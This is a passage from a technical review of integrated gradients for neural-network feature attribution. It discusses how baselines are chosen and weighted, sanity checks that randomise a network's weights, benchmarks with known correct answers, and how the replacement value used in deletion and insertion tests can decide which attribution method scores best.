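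Versions without the smoothing, including one that kept the Fisher–Rao geometry, had worse insertion scores on all six ImageNet networks tested. On ResNet-18, the full method beat integrated gradients on both insertion (0.492 against 0.415, higher is better) and deletion (0.130 against 0.178, lower is better). Its clearest success was on a version of the insertion test that also checks whether attribution sizes match the changes in confidence, where it had the highest average among eleven methods on five of the six networks. Since the researchers tuned the settings for each network and the results depend so much on smoothing, these scores are only weak evidence for the neutral reference itself.

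The method that gradually removes blur did best among the existing methods on the ordinary insertion and deletion tests. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest it may have benefited because these tests also hid pixels with blur, the same effect Sturmfels and colleagues had seen.

They also acknowledge that the final image may not reach the neutral prediction. The attributions then add up to the difference in output between the original image and this final image, which is therefore the real baseline and differs from one photograph to the next. Because the path and its end both depend on the model, the method generally does not satisfy linearity. Tan's proposal generally doesn't either, since a baseline that is neutral for each of two models need not be neutral for their average.

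### Weighting several baselines

In *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) still average over several baselines but object to giving them equal weight. For each baseline, they calculate the integrated gradients and count how many of the top-ranked pixels they must hide to halve the network's score. The fewer pixels this takes, the more weight the baseline gets. If one baseline needs 1,000 pixels and another 4,000, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

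They compared this with expected gradients on six networks, using five to ten baselines per image. Average confidence during the deletion test was 24% to 35% lower than with expected gradients, for example 0.029 instead of 0.045 on ResNet50. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because the weights come from a deletion test on the same image and network, and the evaluation is another deletion test.

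The overlap between the top-ranked pixels and the labelled object is a more independent measure, though still imperfect. Tran and colleagues report improvements of 10% to 17% in this overlap, but their averages for the VGG19 network, 0.427 and 0.457, imply an improvement of 7% rather than the 15% they report.

With this weighting, the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus a weighted average of its outputs for the baselines. The weights differ from image to image, so the attributions for two photographs are relative to different references. Weights that depend on the model also generally break linearity, as does a baseline chosen using the model.

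### The baseline as a question

Another response is that no correct baseline exists because the baseline is part of the question. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare it to the reference point for a car's speed, which is normally the road but could be another car. In their view, a user may choose any baseline, as long as they read the attributions only as an explanation of the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. For example, an insurer can explain a customer's premium relative to the standard customer or to the same customer last year, and the two explanations don't conflict.

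Cui and Fan reject the advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero. They work with object detectors, which return the coordinates of a box around each object. Even a completely black image produces boxes, so a baseline with no signal may not have an output of zero, and it is almost impossible to work backwards from a chosen output to a suitable image. They therefore choose the baseline image first and accept whatever output it has.

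This position works well when the user has a comparison in mind. It is less useful for an ordinary photograph, because few people want to know how the photograph differs from a black image. Cui and Fan use a black image by default, arguing that people and models both read an image from its pixel values, which start at zero. That argument holds only for some encodings of the data, as the input-shift experiments demonstrated.

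They also propose judging an explanation by its attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in the model's output between the input and the baseline. This checks whether the calculation used enough steps, but it can't help choose a baseline, because completeness makes the error zero for every baseline if the calculation is exact.

### The baseline as a setting to report

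Sarpong and Commey, in their survey from July 2026, list the baseline among five choices that can determine the result of an attribution method:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference input
- the path
- the distribution of any random changes to the input
- the rule for passing a score back through the network

For integrated gradients, the choices of baseline and path matter most. The survey ends with a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, based on the principle that every attribution method makes assumptions.

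Sarpong and Commey agree with Cui and Fan that choosing a different baseline means asking a different question. They consider dependence on the baseline a failure only when researchers do not state which baseline they used, or when they present the result as the one true attribution even though it depends on the baseline.

To show how strong the dependence can be, they cite Sturmfels and colleagues as finding that zero and mean baselines can give most features opposite signs. Sturmfels and colleagues do not report this, but such reversals are easy to produce. For the linear model 3x at x = 1, a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 3 and a baseline of 2 gives −3. In any linear model, the sign changes for every feature whose value lies between its two baseline values.

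If a study states its baseline, other researchers can repeat the calculation and see which comparison it makes, but not how different the result would have been with another reasonable baseline. A study of the killer whale model could fully disclose its black baseline and still leave readers with the impression that the black pixel did not matter. Running the method with several baselines would expose this, and each additional baseline requires only one more calculation. When the results agree, as they do for the ranking of electrodes in the depression study, the choice of baseline matters little for that conclusion. Otherwise, the researcher has to argue for one comparison or report them all.

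## Tests against what the model is known to do

Attributions that agree under several baselines can still mislead a user about the model. To test for this, the experimenter needs a fact about the model established without an attribution method. The simplest such fact is how the output changes when one feature is changed and the others are held fixed.

### Two questions about a single feature

Bilodeau and colleagues used this test to check whether attributions mislead about ordinary trained networks, and not only in the worst case their impossibility theorem describes. They took five tables of data (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test examples. They then asked two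 questions about individual features:

- Does raising the feature raise the output?
- Is the output sensitive to the feature?

To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example and varied the feature's value in even steps across the copies, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The answer to the first question is yes if the average output is higher for the copies with raised values than for the copies with lowered values. The answer to the second is yes if the output varies more across the copies than for 80% of a comparison group of other examples.

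The researchers then used a simple rule to answer both questions from the attribution alone. The answer to the first was yes if the attribution exceeded a threshold, and the answer to the second was yes if its absolute value did. They tried 40 thresholds and compared the rate of correct yes answers with the rate of false ones. Equal rates mean the rule does no better than guessing.

Integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. So did SHAP, a popular group of methods that estimate Shapley values. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

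Part of the poor result for the first question comes from the rule, which ignores whether a feature is above or below its baseline. In the standardised tables, a zero baseline is the average. If the data are symmetrical around that average, the rule does no better than chance, even on linear models. A minimum baseline avoids this error because no feature lies below it, which may explain why it did better.

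Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because published applications interpret attributions this way, so the experiment tests a real practice. The experiment underestimates what a user could learn by dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline. But results with the minimum baseline were often close to guessing too, so the sign is not the only problem.

The image results need similar caution. Each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers sampled ten pixels per image. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to black pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image, but this can't explain why the plain gradient failed too. Few users ask about a single pixel, and these experiments did not test whether a heatmap identifies the right region.

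### Asking the model directly

The answer key in these experiments comes from running the model on the inputs in question, which is the alternative Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. At 20 runs per feature, checking ten features separately takes 200 runs.

The check can be guaranteed to miss nothing only if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and we want to detect a change in output of 0.01 as the feature moves through a range of 0.05. If the output changes by that much at some point, it must differ from its original value throughout an interval 0.02 wide around that point, as long as the point is not too close to the edge of the range. The interval covers 40% of the range, so five random trials will land in it at least once with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and no trial will find an effect if the feature has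 none.

The number of trials needed grows quickly when features act together. A network might respond to a watermark only when ten pixels change in a particular combination. Each random trial then finds the effect with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. By this calculation, a 90% chance of finding it at least once takes about 22,000 trials. Bilodeau and colleagues give roughly 20,000 for their ten-feature example. With 20 features, the same calculation gives about 200 million.

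Users also rarely know how fast a network's output can change. If it can change ten times as fast as they assumed, the interval in the one-feature example shrinks to 0.002, and five trials detect the effect only 18% of the time. Direct querying is therefore most practical for a few features or for a specific change. For example, a doctor's question about one higher dose takes a single extra run to answer.

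### Randomizing the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested only whether a heatmap depends at all on what the network has learned. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down towards the input, and recalculated the heatmap at each stage. If the heatmap barely changes, it can't help anyone debug the trained network.

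When researchers randomized layers of an ImageNet network, the plain gradient's heatmap changed substantially and Guided Backprop's hardly changed. The result for integrated gradients depended on how they compared the heatmaps. In the heatmap for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers, and the absolute values of the attributions ranked much as they had before. With the signs included, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

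In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The signs of the integrated gradients attributions changed, but the shapes of the digits were still clear in the heatmaps. The researchers warned that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation.

The shapes survive because integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels tend to get large attributions, positive or negative, even if the slopes are random. (For a linear model, the paper prints half the correct attribution, which would violate completeness, but the argument does not depend on this.)

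Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already replied to an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). That version compared the absolute values of attributions on MNIST, where nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black. These pixels get zero attribution for every network, so the absolute values of two heatmaps would have a rank correlation of about 0.98 even if the values in the other pixels were random and unrelated.

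Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 images. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4, the same as the correlation between two copies of an image multiplied by different sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs of the attributions, it fell to zero. The sum of the attributions also approached zero as the network lost its ability to recognise the digit, but heatmaps usually don't show this because software rescales each one to the full range of colours.

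The reply shows that the attribution values depend on the learned weights, but not that they are correct. Sundararajan and Taly say they have not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy. They also accept that people look at the pictures rather than the values, so a display that drops the signs can make the pictures for a trained and an untrained network look alike.

Binder, Weber and colleagues later questioned the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They proved that random noise scores close to the best possible on one of the test's similarity measures, because two independent noise patterns do not resemble each other. A method can therefore score well on that measure by being noisy.

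They also pointed out that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake in a photograph, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a correct heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after the randomization. In a network with connections that skip layers, randomizing one layer changed the class scores only partly, so a correct explanation should also change only partly.

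*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient passed.

Integrated gradients did well on a recent version of the test that deals with some of these objections. *GNN-VIEW* randomized all the weights of a weather-forecasting network at once, and did this five times with different random numbers. Any two networks with the same architecture may produce somewhat similar attributions, so the study used the similarity between the random networks' attributions as a control. The trained network's attributions were less similar to the random networks' attributions than those were to one another, and their spatial patterns had almost no correlation with the input fields. These results held for 50 forecasts chosen at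 random and for 50 of the least accurate ones. Multiplying the gradient by the input, which is much faster, also passed.

### Tests where the right answer is known

Attributions must at least depend on the model's weights. A stricter test compares them with a correct answer, which researchers can calculate if they know the process that generated the data.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simple chaotic flow. They trained a ReLU network to predict the three variables a short time ahead, and its error was 0.67%. They used the equations to calculate how strongly each future value depends on each current value. They then put these true slopes into the formulas of different attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to get a reference for each type of method.

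Integrated gradients matched its own reference well. The attribution methods agreed in sign with their matching reference in 90% to 100% of the cases that counted, and the sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99, apart from one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. Against a reference meant for another type of method, the signs agreed in 65% to 76% of cases and the sizes correlated at 0.19 to 0.33.

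This result is favourable because integrated gradients gave almost the same attributions for the network as it would have given for the real system. But the reference uses the same formula, so the comparison does not test whether that formula measures something useful. Higgs and colleagues therefore treat each reference as correct only for the type of method it matches.

The attributions often agreed least with the physics where the network's forecasts were best. The system's states trace out two lobes. Within a lobe, small errors hardly grow, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong slopes. In the corridor between the lobes, errors grow quickly and the forecasts were less accurate, but the attributions agreed better with the physics. A mismatch in the lobes may therefore come from the network, in which case integrated gradients would be correctly reflecting the network's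 faults.

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) created three classification tasks with 20 features, only five or six of which influenced the labels. Katakam proposes a rival method of the same name, which filters the gradient using typical gradients from the training data and then multiplies it by the distance from the average. The table shows the share of total absolute attribution that each method gave to the irrelevant features. Spreading attribution evenly across all features would give the irrelevant ones 70% to 75%.

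| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Task with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 29.9% | 46.1% | 53.6% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |

Some of this attribution may be correct. On the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam added random noise when assigning the labels, yet the networks classified every training example correctly. They must have memorised some of that noise, probably using features unrelated to the label. Katakam scored only correctly classified test examples, but a network can reach the right label while using an irrelevant feature.

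On the nonlinear tasks, the benchmark also scores attributions against the true gradient multiplied by the input. One of its class scores is x₀·x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1.5, 1), the gradient times the input is (1.5, 1.5, 1), so x₂ ranks last. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero splits the product equally between its two factors and gives (0.75, 0.75, 1), so x₂ ranks first. Integrated gradients would therefore lose marks even if it were computed exactly on the true function.

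The linear task avoids this conflict because both formulas agree on a linear function, so it provides the fairest evidence here against integrated gradients. On this task, integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the correct answer, compared with 0.64 for SHAP, 0.70 for LIME and 0.71 for AGOP-IxG.

Katakam found hardly any difference between five attribution methods on real data about incomes and credit card defaults. Katakam replaced the features with the highest average attributions by their means, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost. Retraining lets the network adapt to the altered data, so unfamiliar inputs are less of a problem. Integrated gradients ranked first on the income data and fourth on the credit data, but on both datasets the scores were about 0.4 and the best and worst differed by less than 0.01.

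Experiments on the trained network itself provide a better standard for judging an attribution method, because the network's own mistakes then do not count against the method. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) took a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 604 types of connection, disabled each type in turn, and recorded the effect on the model's behaviour. The attributions in this study are for connections rather than input features, but the principle is the same.

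Disabling a connection can mean replacing its signal with zero or with an average from other stimuli. Integrated gradients agreed substantially better with the measured effects when its baseline matched the replacement. The improvement was larger for a method that uses a single gradient and needs less computation. When the replacement was an average, using it as the baseline raised that method's rank correlation with the measured effects from 0.126 to 0.872. Even with a mismatched baseline, the method separated important from unimportant connections well, so the mismatch mainly damaged the finer ranking.

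### How the replacement value decides deletion scores

Experiments like this can't test every combination of pixels in an image, so most image studies score attributions by deletion or insertion. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026) still uses both scores, among other measures, to compare variants of integrated gradients. Both tests must replace the missing pixels with something, and Picard, Boissin and colleagues prove in *Back to the Baseline* (2024) that the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best, even for a linear model.

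The model 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 8 at the input (1, 5). The plain gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives (3, 5), which ranks x₂ first. A deletion test removes features in ranked order and favors the ranking for which the output falls faster.

| How the test alters a feature | Output after altering x₁ first | Output after altering x₂ first | Better ranking |
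|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with 0 | 5 | 3 | Integrated gradients |
| Subtract random noise that averages 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | Plain gradient |

Both methods describe this model correctly. The gradient measures the effect of changing each feature by the same amount, and integrated gradients measures the effect of resetting it to zero. Picard and colleagues state their result for a test that adds noise between 0 and 1 to the feature. The example subtracts the noise instead, because adding it would raise the output here and reverse the order.

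In a linear model, replacing xᵢ with a value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. Integrated gradients with baseline r gives the feature the same attribution. A deletion test on a linear model therefore favours whichever baseline matches the test's replacement value. Blurred baselines do better in tests that delete by blurring, which suggests that something similar happens in deep networks.

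The deletion results in *GNN-VIEW* also favour integrated gradients, and they come from a matched test of this kind. The study replaced inputs with their training averages and used long-term averages as the baseline. Removing inputs in order of attribution changed the forecast more than removing them at random or by size. The study also removed each of the 166 input fields separately, and the attributions predicted the resulting changes better than the fields' sizes did.

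The study also took care never to remove the previous value at the target location. The network copies that value directly into its forecast, so any ranking that put it first would otherwise have looked good. But a different replacement for the removed inputs might favour another method, and multiplying the gradient by the input also did well in this test.

For deep image networks, Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using replacements for the original pixels such as noise, single colours and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed considerably depending on the replacement. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. The stability may only mean that the same methods are always quickest to turn an unnatural image back into a recognisable one.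 DiffID combines the two scores, so it has both problems.

None of the usual replacements removed the information in a region while keeping the image natural. Some were not even neutral, since the network confidently classified images made entirely of those replacement values as objects. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image for each network that brings the activity in its second-to-last layer close to zero. This improved the balance between removing information and keeping the image natural, but the test still uses a single replacement, and the method that scores best with it could score worse than others with a different one.
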